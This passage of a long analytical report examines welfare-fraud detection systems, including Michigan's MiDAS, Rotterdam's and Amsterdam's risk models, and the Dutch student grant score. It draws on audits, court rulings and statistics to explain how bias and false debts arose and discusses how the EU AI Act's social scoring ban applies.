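Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued the agency in state court in 2015, arguing that it had taken their property without due process, meaning proper notice and a chance to respond. The agency replied that they had sued too late. In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the harm began when the agency seized a person's tax refund or wages, not when it made the fraud finding. The ruling let the case continue, but only people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015 could join it, according to the State of Michigan (2022). MiDAS had been running for almost a year and a half by that date.

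A harder question was whether anyone could claim damages from the state for violating its constitution. In July 2022 the court ruled four to three that they could if state law offered no other remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). That October the state agreed to pay $20 million. The Ford School calculated that the claimants would get back more than the agency had falsely claimed from them, but they had waited nearly nine years.

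Michigan claimants won compensation from the state but could not hold its officials personally liable. Patti Cahoo and other claimants sued contractors and agency officials in a separate federal case. In June 2023 a divided federal appeals court sharply criticised the system but held that the agency's leaders need not face a jury, according to *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023).

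The state also agreed to broad reforms of the system in 2017 and later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan.

### Neither system scored personal traits

As the courts describe them, both systems compared income records and applied fixed rules, so they may be too simple to count as AI under the EU Act. Unlike the Dutch childcare model and Leila's risk score, neither used patterns in other people's cases to estimate how likely someone was to cheat. Both could produce a false debt without data on a person's nationality, address history or family circumstances.

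MiDAS in effect judged whether people were honest, because a finding of fraud means that someone lied. But it based the judgment on an averaged wage and a questionnaire, not on a profile of the person. Robodebt's recovery fee reflected a similar assumption. Many people who objected to the 2021 settlement told the court they felt ashamed and hurt at being wrongly branded "welfare cheats", although the software had assessed only their income.

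## What did audits of welfare fraud models find?

SyRI's risk model remained secret, but outsiders have learned much more about three other Dutch systems that scored people: a machine-learning model in Rotterdam, another that Amsterdam tried to make fair, and a points score for student grants. Less is public about the models that agencies in Britain, Sweden, France and Denmark have used.

### Rotterdam's 315 variables

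About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model to give each of them a score between 0 and 1, and it investigated roughly the 1,000 highest scorers a year. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address. Others had home visits, where investigators reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes. The city had built the model with the consulting firm Accenture, which promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in a white paper, according to the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism.

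In 2023 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of the model. After almost two years of requests, the city had given the journalists the model and its code but withheld the training data, the past cases used to build the model. However, it had accidentally left those data in the code of some charts. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain how they tested the model.

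The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, caseworkers' comments on people's appearance and about 20 measures of language. It combined 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The journalists compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. To isolate the effect of a single trait, they also scored two copies of the data that differed only in that trait, for example with everyone listed as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other.

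If everyone in the data had poor Dutch, about 2.2 times as many people would pass the threshold for investigation as if everyone had good Dutch. Women were about 1.25 times as likely as men to pass it, and people with money problems were more than twice as likely as people without. Parents appeared among the highest scorers 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest, though having a child alone explained little of this. A fictional migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a fictional single Dutch man.

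Age affected the score more than any other variable, and younger people scored higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, or 0.4% of the total, although that age group made up almost 7% of the city's welfare recipients.

The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. Investigators had found some breach of the rules among about 21% of randomly chosen recipients, so if the 50% refers to the hit rate, about 32 of every 100 people the model flagged had broken a rule and 68 had not. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the accuracy curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, because a model can separate people poorly overall and still do better than chance among those it scores highest. But an extra 11 cases per 100 checks is a modest gain for a system that used so much personal information.

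Braun and colleagues did not know which people in the data had actually broken the rules, so they could show what raised a score but not whether women or migrants were wrongly flagged more often. If younger people really made more mistakes, an accurate model would also score them higher. Selecting people by language could still be discriminatory even if the model were accurate, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards it as indirect discrimination by origin.

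Rotterdam paused the model in mid-2021, after external auditors had criticised it and the city's own tests had found bias that the city could not remove. The city had already changed the model's variables four times. The pause came before the journalists' 2023 investigation, which some later accounts wrongly say forced the city to stop. Rotterdam accepted the journalists' findings and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It was working on a new model at the time but declined to share the details.

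### How past investigations distort a model

Rotterdam trained its model on people it had already investigated. The city had chosen some at random, others after anonymous tips, and others for themed investigations, such as a check on all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of the random sample.

Checking one group more often doesn't necessarily bias a model. If a city checks 200 random claimants in one district and 20 in another, and 10% of the claims in each are wrong, a model trained on those files would find the same error rate in both. But the model can become biased if the city chooses people from each group for different reasons. Suppose 10% of claims are wrong among both men and women. The city checks 100 women after tips and finds 40 wrong claims, then checks 100 men for a themed study and finds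 10. The model will give women higher scores, although women in general are no more likely than men to make mistakes.

Bias also arises if an agency treats every unchecked claim as correct. In the two districts above, investigators would have found 20 wrong claims in one and two in the other. If each district has 1,000 claimants, the first would appear to have an error rate ten times as high. The model's scores would then lead the agency to send more investigators there, and they would find more errors.

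A model also repeats caseworkers' judgements. If a caseworker had wrongly recorded Leila's €300 of arrears as undeclared income, the agency would have added a false example of fraud to its training data. People with irregular hours and a new address would score slightly higher the following year.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam had already used and dropped a cruder score. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a spreadsheet that more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used for two decades. Its risk indicators included living in a low-income neighbourhood and working as a taxi driver.

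In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening new welfare applications. Caseworkers were doing this by hand and sending suspicious applications to investigators, who found nothing wrong more than half the time. The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share of them to find problems. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), part of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

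Smart Check used 15 variables, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each variable adds to a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

A council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but still opposed the project. In March 2022 the group argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring all of them was disproportionate.

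The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, even though the city had left nationality out of its inputs. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city checked its caseworkers for bias too, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. They tended to do the opposite, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

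To correct the model, the designers changed how much each past case counted. They gave more weight to applications that had deserved investigation if the applicant had a Western nationality, and to applications that had not if the applicant had a non-Western nationality. They gave the other applications less weight. The gap in false flags between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

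The city then used it on nearly 1,600 real applications between June and August 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, with almost the same hit rate. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

Part of the explanation is that more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the scores were probably too high for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that a higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The inflated scores would not explain why the bias changed direction.

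Chance may explain some of the gap between men and women. Neither the Pulitzer Center nor Lighthouse Reports gives the number of false flags in the pilot. If there were 100, from equal numbers of male and female applicants, a 22% gap would mean 55 women and 45 men, and a fair model could easily produce that split. The two accounts also disagree about how the model was compared with staff. The Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening, which would mean the city compared the model with decisions on other people's applications.

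Rutger Groot Wassink, Amsterdam's alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because he could not justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted another 12 months. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. In March 2025 Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser, said the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. Caseworkers have gone back to screening by hand, and by mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

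### Why correcting one bias worsened another

Amsterdam had to decide what "fair" meant. It chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated several other measures for the original model:

| | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
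| Falsely flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Falsely flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Hit rate | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model disadvantaged foreign nationals on the first three measures, but by hit rate it disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be false.

This happens when wrong applications are more common in one group than in the other. For example, one group of 100 applicants might include 20 wrong applications and another group of 100 might include 40. Suppose a model finds half of the wrong applications in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group have wrong applications. In the first group it flags 20 people, including 10 of the 80 correct applicants, or 12.5%. In the second it flags 40 people, including 20 of the 60 correct applicants, or 33%. A correct applicant in the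 second group is therefore almost three times as likely to face an investigation, even though the model has the same hit rate and finds the same share of wrong applications in both groups.

A bad model can improve on several measures of bias at once, although an imperfect model cannot satisfy all of them if error rates differ. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. In Amsterdam, the gap in hit rates did grow after the correction.

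The figures in the table imply that about 60% of foreign nationals' applications and 47% of Dutch nationals' deserved investigation. Those rates depend on the judgement of city staff, and the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so these data can't show how much of the difference was real.

Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the correction also widened that gap. A city spokesperson said that the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, had warned that a model corrected for migrants in general could still treat migrant women unfairly.

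### The student grant score

DUO, the Dutch education agency, pays students a larger grant if they live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a score from 0 to 180 to find students who had registered at another address but didn't live there. Younger students, vocational students and those living close to their parents got more points. The points were fixed and involved no machine learning. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk. Staff then reviewed the list and chose whom to visit at home.

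In June 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had defended in these cases had a migration background. This figure left out students who had not found a lawyer. DUO commissioned Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, to examine the whole process.

Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that DUO found misuse among 3.6% of students in a random sample from 2014 and 3.8% in one from 2017. When it used the score and staff selection together, it found misuse among 38.9% of those selected in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. These results were good at first sight, at around ten times the random-sample rate compared with one and a half times in Rotterdam, but six in ten flags were still false.

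The figures don't show how much the score contributed, because staff also considered facts such as the size of the home and the number of residents. The random samples gave no consistent evidence that age or type of education predicted misuse, and only some of the distance categories did. Distance also counted twice. Students registered in the same postcode area as their parents had scores 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a visit, probably because staff had instructions to look for students living near their parents.

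DUO had no data on students' origins. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied totals for groups of students without identifying anyone. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used them to compare students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe, with students of Dutch origin:

| Stage in 2014 | How many times as likely |
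|---|---|
| High-risk score | 2.0 |
| Selected by staff for a home visit | 6.2 |
| Visited, with no misuse found | 3.0 |

The score doubled the chance that students with a non-European background were treated as high risk. Even among students with high-risk scores, staff were also 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, and suggested that instructions such as skipping student houses could have produced this disparity.

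If the last two ratios both refer to all grant recipients, visits to students with a non-European background must have found misuse more often. That does not show that these students cheated more, because staff chose the two groups in different ways and Algorithm Audit could not examine bias in the visits themselves. The random samples were too small to determine whether they did.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether an auditor could have found the bias without data on students' origins. Their software split 214,599 students into three groups with different shares of high-risk scores. In one group, half of the students had high-risk scores. People in this group were more often vocational students living near their parents, and an estimated 41% had a non-European background, compared with 10% in the group with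 the lowest share of high-risk scores (3%).

The method could alert an agency to groups worth examining. But the software grouped students by the same three characteristics that determined the score, so it was certain to find much of DUO's own rule. The researchers still needed the national statistics to find out who was in each group.

### What DUO has to repay

The Dutch government apologised in March 2024. The data protection regulator found the score discriminatory and unlawful because DUO had no objective justification for its criteria, Computable reported. In October 2024 a court in Overijssel rejected evidence obtained through DUO's discriminatory selection. The government then decided to reverse all fines and repayment demands from 2012 to June 2023, at a cost of €61 million. The Dutch Ministry of Education acknowledged that this would also benefit students who had deliberately cheated.

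In April 2026 the minister accepted that the state was liable for further damage. The Dutch Ministry of Education's *Studiefinanciering* (2026) sets out these offers:

- About 12,000 people who had a home visit but no penalty will be offered €500.
- About 10,000 people with a penalty will be offered €2,000 plus interest, in addition to their refund, or can ask for an individual assessment.
- Up to 4,000 people visited during trials between 2009 and 2012 must come forward themselves, because DUO does not have complete records of them.

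The ministry expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. DUO will handle the claims itself, although some former students doubted that it would be objective. DUO started the refunds in September 2025 and expects to finish them in 2028 and the compensation in 2030.

### Britain, Sweden, France and Denmark

In February 2024, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions analysed its own fraud model for Universal Credit advances and found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Guardian reported the findings that December. The released version of the analysis concealed which groups fared worse. The department replied that a member of staff always makes the final decision, and has kept using the model.

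In Sweden, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed a model that the Social Insurance Agency used to check benefit claims from parents caring for sick children. In 2024 they reported that it disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. The agency said its system complied with the law. Sweden's data protection authority opened an inquiry in 2025 and closed it that November because the agency had stopped using the model.

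France's family benefits agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. In October 2024, organisations including Amnesty International and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring, arguing that it discriminated against people on low incomes and people with disabilities. The case was still in court in mid-2025.

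Amnesty International studied the fraud models of Denmark's benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark, between May 2022 and April 2024. It examined the models' design and their effects on people but did not measure hit rates. Amnesty argued that the system might amount to prohibited social scoring, which the authority denied. The authority's software supplier, NNIT, cited confidentiality and gave no further details of its contract, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

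### What random samples add

Random checks give Rotterdam and DUO a baseline for their hit rates, and can also show whether a model's errors affect some groups more than others. The Swedish journalists could use the outcomes of such checks to compare groups in this way.

Small samples are of little use for comparing groups. DUO's 2014 sample of 387 students had a misuse rate of 3.6%, or about 14 cases, spread over four types of education, five age groups and nine distance categories. By a standard statistical calculation, an auditor would need about 750 students from each of two groups to reliably detect a difference between misuse rates of 3% and 6%. At DUO's rate, about 27 of every 28 students checked would have done nothing wrong.

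A lighter check reduces that burden. DUO has selected students at random since June 2023, and in a trial it asked some to send proof of where they lived, such as a lease. A large share did, so most of the group did not need a home visit. DUO plans to make these checks permanent.

The commission that urged a halt to data-driven profiling in May 2026 cited DUO as an example, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. DUO is nevertheless preparing a new risk model. The Dutch Ministry of Education's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) says the agency still lacks enough clean, reliable data on past checks to validate such a model. DUO's older records mostly show whom the discredited score and DUO's staff selected. The random checks avoid that problem, but if misuse is still below 4%, they will produce few cases of misuse to build a model from.

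## Which design features caused the harm?

DUO's student grant score was a sum of fixed points and Robodebt had no risk score, so machine learning cannot have caused the harm in either. The table compares the five systems by other features that could have caused harm.

| Feature | SyRI | Childcare benefits | Robodebt | MiDAS | Student grant profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False inference from data to wrongdoing | Unknown: secret indicators | Yes: mistakes became fraud | Yes: averages became debts | Yes: averages became fraud | Partly: weak home visits |
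| Traits or proxies as inputs | Possibly: integration orders | Yes: citizenship | No | No | Yes: education, age, distance |
| Data pooled from many agencies | Yes: 17 categories | Mostly one authority | Two agencies | No | Little |
| Consequences without staff review | No | Partly: payments stopped first | Yes, in most cases | Yes, until August 2015 | No |
| Burden of proof moved to recipient | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
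| Severe automatic penalties | No | Yes: full repayment | Smaller: 10% fee | Yes: four times the overpayment | Not automatic |
| Weak notice or appeal | Yes: no notice | Yes: no reasons | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| No tracking of errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reviewed from 2016 | Few checks, no evaluation |
| No clear legal basis | Law lacked safeguards | For nationality data, not repayments | Yes | Averaging later disallowed | For the selection criteria |

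Some entries are judgements, especially for SyRI, because the state kept its model secret. To find out which features mattered, one can imagine removing them one at a time and ask what harm would have remained.

### Averaging, with and without staff

Owen would have had no debt without averaging, whatever the department did about letters or penalties. Removing only the automation might not have prevented it. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the Commission's overview, describes a manual version of Robodebt that the department ran in 2015. Staff handled the cases but still relied on tax data to raise a debt if the recipient did not reply, so they would have reached the same figure as the computer. In earlier years, officers had avoided this mistake because they had to get employers' pay records.

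Australian agencies also miscalculated debts for decades without Robodebt. When they could not tell exactly when someone had earned wages, they spread the wages over two or more benefit fortnights, which the law did not allow. Klapdor reports in *Miscalculation*, a parliamentary briefing, that officials estimate this method, called income apportionment, could affect 5.3 million debts held by 2.9 million people. In Klapdor's example, the method creates a false overpayment of $62.70 over two fortnights. Robodebt, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons in lawfulness* (2023) treats as a separate practice, could produce much larger errors because it often spread income over a whole year.

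An agency that doesn't know exactly when someone earned income does not have to average it. In 2026 Australia's High Court ruled on a grocery worker whose payslips gave weekly totals but not the days he had worked. He argued that the department could not count income without knowing when he had earned it. The court held that the department must count such income in the fortnight in which it can establish that he received it (Dino, 2026, *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*). Under that rule, Owen's payslips or bank statements would clear him.

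The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that its software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). This final count covers more cases than the interim one in section 5 and seems to sort them differently. As with the interim figures, the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, but involving investigators certainly did not remove the problem.

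The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid and owed the money but had not intended to cheat, so the fraud accusation was false. Averaging explained most of the reversals in the staff cases reviewed by May 2017, but staff cases made up less than a quarter of all reversals in the final count. Banning averaging alone would therefore still have allowed many false accusations.

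Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) describe Robodebt as automating the inference, the decision and the action that followed. Staff who become involved later may act on an earlier mistake. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, applies safety engineering methods to the Dutch childcare affair and gives an example. A ticked box marked "1x1" meant that a case needed further assessment, but debt collection staff believed it marked proven fraud, so parents lost the right to a personal payment plan.

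The Royal Commission called "removing the human element" a key factor in Robodebt's harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. That is true if the human element means an officer who must find evidence before claiming money, but much less true if it means one who only confirms the software's result.

### Penalties, silence and missing explanations

The invented examples in sections 4 and 5 show roughly how much of each debt came from penalties. The all-or-nothing rule accounts for 99% of the Dutch parent's debt, and Michigan's penalty accounts for 80% of Owen's. In Australia, the recovery fee would have been only 9% of Owen's debt.

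The burden of proof mattered most to people who did not reply, the majority in Robodebt's 2015 pilots. If the department had been required to prove each debt, these people would have owed nothing until an officer had investigated, but the department would also have collected real debts more slowly.

Better letters would have helped people who still had their payslips, but not those who could no longer get them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and publish the rules behind them. It also recommended that they not start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows this. A similar rule for payments would have helped Dutch parents, whose payments the tax authority stopped before anyone had confirmed a mistake.

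DUO lost one in four court cases over the grant, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). That suggests its home visits were unreliable even after staff had selected which students to visit. Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reported that inspectors also questioned neighbours, whose answers were vague and impossible to correct afterwards. Students can challenge such evidence on appeal only if they find out about it and can get a lawyer.

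### Traits, pooled data, uncounted errors and the law

Removing the scores would have reduced the discrimination without ending it. Without citizenship as a risk factor, the childcare model would probably have selected fewer foreign parents, but officials would still have investigated everyone of Ghanaian nationality, and the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families. DUO's staff also treated students unequally. According to Cursor, it was already known during trials in 2010 that they mainly selected vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for visits. Algorithm Audit did not find prejudice by individual officials, but the disparity grew when staff chose whom to visit.

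SyRI could not have existed without pooling data. Pooling matters less in the other systems. Robodebt used only the two sources that the department had already matched for years. Pooling lets the state look into much more of a person's life, but it does not by itself create a false debt.

Counting errors could have prevented later wrong decisions, though not the first. The Australian department launched its online system without properly evaluating the 2015 trials. DUO never evaluated how its algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), even though it had taken random samples that could have served as a baseline. Amsterdam did measure its model's false flags and ended the pilot within months.

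In the childcare affair the authority used unchecked suspicions as data. It kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, and any signal about them went to a caseworker. Until 2019 it also used the list to train and test its risk models. Enbergs and colleagues call this a runaway feedback loop, because being on the list made a person more likely to be scrutinized and found fraudulent, whether or not the finding was correct. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

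If Parliament had authorised Robodebt's averaging, Owen's debt would have been lawful but still false. Asking for that law might have stopped the scheme, though. Parliament would have had to change retrospectively the rules under which people had received benefits years earlier, and the Royal Commission expected strong opposition to that. In the Dutch case, by contrast, the law itself was rigid. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the first parliamentary inquiry, the law had no hardship clause, and the administrative courts applied it more ruthlessly than it required.

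### What harm remains when the score is accurate?

Owen's debt is a harm caused by an error, and correcting the calculation removes it. Other harms remain even if the data and the score are right. Suppose that 31% of people with Leila's score of 0.31 have incorrect claims. Her score is then accurate, but 69 of every 100 people who share it have correct claims and may still face a check.

The same holds for whole groups. Suppose 6% of vocational students misuse the grant and 3% of other students do. An agency that visits only vocational students will find twice as many cases per visit as one that visits only the others. But 94 of every 100 students it visits will be honest, and they will have come under suspicion because of the type of course they take. DUO used risk factors to select about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. The Dutch data protection regulator found that these factors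 rested on "experience and common sense", DataGuidance reported.

When the government cancelled DUO's penalties, students who had deliberately cheated benefited too. Even when a home visit correctly found cheating, that did not excuse the discrimination in selecting the student for inspection.

SyRI's main harm was the surveillance of whole districts. A better model would not have prevented this, because it would have needed the same records, including those of people who had claimed no benefits.

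A correct debt can also cause harm if the agency collects it badly. Some people who received Robodebt letters had been overpaid, but the department demanded the money years after they had spent it and could not clearly explain how much they owed or why. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, nobody knows how many of the debts were too small to cover the cost of recovering them.

### Is profiling itself the wrong?

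Amnesty International and others object to risk profiling itself (section 2). Their objection explains the harm in SyRI and the student grant checks well, because much of that harm would remain even if the scores were accurate. It also explains why the childcare model was discriminatory whether or not a selected family later lost money.

Profiling does not explain the harm from Robodebt or MiDAS, which caused false debts and false accusations on a very large scale without profiling anyone. Averaging uses only Owen's own income, not other people's conduct, though it could be called a kind of generalisation because it treats him as if his wages were steady.

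Not all critics of profiling see it as the root cause either. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* argues that the childcare model reflected xenophobic assumptions but that the root causes of the affair lay in the political climate.

### Did harsh law and management do the damage?

The rival explanation is that politicians and managers made harmful choices, and the software only carried them out on a larger scale. *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), the report of the second Dutch parliamentary inquiry, strongly supports this explanation. It found that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes. It also criticised the business cases that made fraud checks pay for themselves, which encouraged agencies to look for fraud even where there was none.

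In Australia, the drive for savings came from the top of government. Moynihan notes in *Robodebt* that Tony Abbott's government took office in 2013 with a pledge to cut spending by recovering fraudulent or overpaid benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's finding that a senior official misled colleagues also supports this explanation. The Australian Government accepts that ministers of the former government bear ultimate responsibility. The software averaged people's income as its designers intended.

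Scale helped make the scheme possible. Officers working at the pace of the old manual reviews would have needed 43 years to get through the discrepancies in the original plan. The promised savings therefore depended on automation, although the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff.

In the Netherlands, too, software did more than increase the scale of the harm. The second inquiry found that risk-based checks had made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion, and that sharing "unsubstantiated risk scores" had made the consequences worse. It therefore treats scoring as both aggravating a harsh policy and violating rights in itself, which fits the evidence better than either explanation alone.

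The Dutch evidence is not enough to determine how much each cause contributed. The Dutch House of Representatives excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality from its 2020 inquiry, so the inquiry's emphasis on law and administration does not mean that the model mattered little. The inquiry also focused on 2013 onward, when the model was already coming into use, so it offers no comparison with earlier years. The causes of harm in Robodebt are also hard to separate because it changed five parts of the old procedure at once, and comparing it with the 2015 manual version isolates only the effect of automation.

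To separate the causes of harm in the childcare affair, researchers would need to know whether a model, an official or a group investigation selected each family, and how much the authority then reclaimed from it. They would also need a sample of families who were not selected, to find out how many had made the same small mistakes.

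## When is data unrelated to a benefit, and when is treatment disproportionate?

Some of the harm in the Dutch, Australian and Michigan cases came from the data an agency used, and some from what it did to people afterwards. The last condition of the social scoring ban addresses both, since it can be met either by worse treatment in a context unrelated to the data or by treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The AI Act doesn't define "unrelated" or "disproportionate", so agencies have to rely largely on the European Commission's examples.

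### The same data on both sides of the line

The European Commission treats data as unrelated if they come from a context with no apparent connection to the purpose of the score. Its guidelines give these examples:

| Purpose of the score | Relevant data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| Finding fraud in household allowances | Data relevant to allocating the benefit | Spouse's nationality or ethnic origin, internet connection, behaviour on social platforms, performance at work |
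| Deciding who gets help finding work | Age, education | Marital status, chronic illness, addiction |
| Choosing tax returns to inspect | Income, property, cars, family members | Social habits, internet connection |
| Finding fraud in student housing grants | None named | Internet connection, family status, level of education |
| Pricing life insurance | None named | Spending and other financial data from a bank |

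Whether a variable is related depends on what it is used for. Education is relevant to helping someone find work but not to finding fraud in student grants. Family data are relevant to a tax return but not to a student grant.

Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. A chronic illness can limit the work someone is able to do, so a labour agency has an obvious reason to know about it. The European Commission may count it as unrelated because the agency in its example uses it to decide who gets support at all, rather than which job would suit them. Poland abandoned a similar system after it was found unconstitutional. Yet the guidelines also allow authorities to use data from refugee camps, such as how well residents complied with rules, in decisions about employment, even though obedience in a camp seems less relevant to a job than illness is.

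The test in the European Commission's guidelines also differs from the wording of the Act, which compares the context where the data arose with the context where the treatment happens. Suppose Leila were married and the allowance form asked for her husband's nationality to check his right of residence. If the office also used his nationality to score her for fraud, the data and the treatment would belong to the same context, so the Act's wording might not apply. Under the guidelines, the data would still be unrelated, because his nationality has nothing to do with fraud. The guidelines protect claimants better, but a court could prefer the Act's narrower wording.

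### Contextual integrity

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. She argued that privacy means information moves according to the norms of the setting where people shared it, not that it stays secret or under their control. Describing such a movement requires naming five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes.

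Suppose Leila tells her doctor that she is depressed. He follows the norms of medicine if he tells a specialist he refers her to, but breaks them if he tells the housing office, even if the information is true and the office keeps it secure. By contrast, she declared her income on a form for a means-tested benefit, and most people would expect the office to check it against tax records.

Nissenbaum presumes that a new use of information is unacceptable if it breaks existing norms. The use can still be acceptable if it serves the aims and values of the setting better than the old practice did, since otherwise no practice could ever change. Her theory can therefore be used to identify which uses need a justification, but people can still disagree about whether the justification is good enough.

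The ban is narrower than the theory because it applies only if a score leads to worse treatment. If the housing office obtained Leila's medical records and never scored anyone, it would break the norms of medicine but not Article 5(1)(c), though data protection law would still apply. The Future of Privacy Forum links the part of the ban that covers unrelated data to the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, which requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes.

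### Four criteria and four hard cases

A regulator could use at least four criteria to decide whether data are related to a benefit:

- **Correlation:** the data help to predict which claims are wrong.
- **Benefit law:** a statute names the data as relevant to the benefit.
- **Reasonable expectation:** the claimant would expect the agency to use the data for this purpose.
- **Causal connection:** meeting or breaking a legal condition of the benefit would itself change the data.

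The European Commission's guidelines mention laws that specify relevant data, and the person's reasonable expectations. They do not say that a correlation is enough. The criteria give different answers for several kinds of data:

| Data | Correlation | Benefit law | Reasonable expectation | Causal connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water or electricity use, to find an undeclared partner | Probably related | Related where a statute says so | Mostly unrelated | Related |
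| Foreign travel | Possibly related | Related if the benefit limits time abroad | Depends on the source | Related if the benefit limits time abroad |
| Postcode | Possibly related | Related to calculating some benefits | Unrelated as a sign of fraud | Unrelated |
| Debts | Possibly related | Related if the benefit takes debts into account | Mostly unrelated | Usually weak |

Water use is the clearest case of disagreement. According to the Crossroads Bank for Social Security, which exchanges data between Belgian social security bodies, claimants can gain by registering at a false address or hiding a partner because some benefits are higher for people in certain family situations. At least once a year since 2016, water and energy suppliers have had to send the Crossroads Bank the address and consumption data of customers whose use deviates from the average. Inspectors can combine the data with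 other records to flag suspected fraud.

A human rights group asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the law. In March 2018 the court upheld it, according to Eubelius (2018), the law firm that defended it for the government. The court gave weight to rules that let the authorities process only necessary data and use them only to corroborate other evidence. The judgment concerned the right to private life and came before the AI Act, so it doesn't settle whether the data are unrelated under the ban.

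A second person in a home normally uses water, so consumption is causally connected to the household condition. That connection existed before 2016, but if benefit law is the criterion, the data became related only when parliament passed the law. Few customers would have expected their water meter readings to affect whether inspectors visited them. The conclusion in Section 2 that the objection to pooling data is more persuasive for water and electricity than for income is right about people's expectations, but not about the causal connection.

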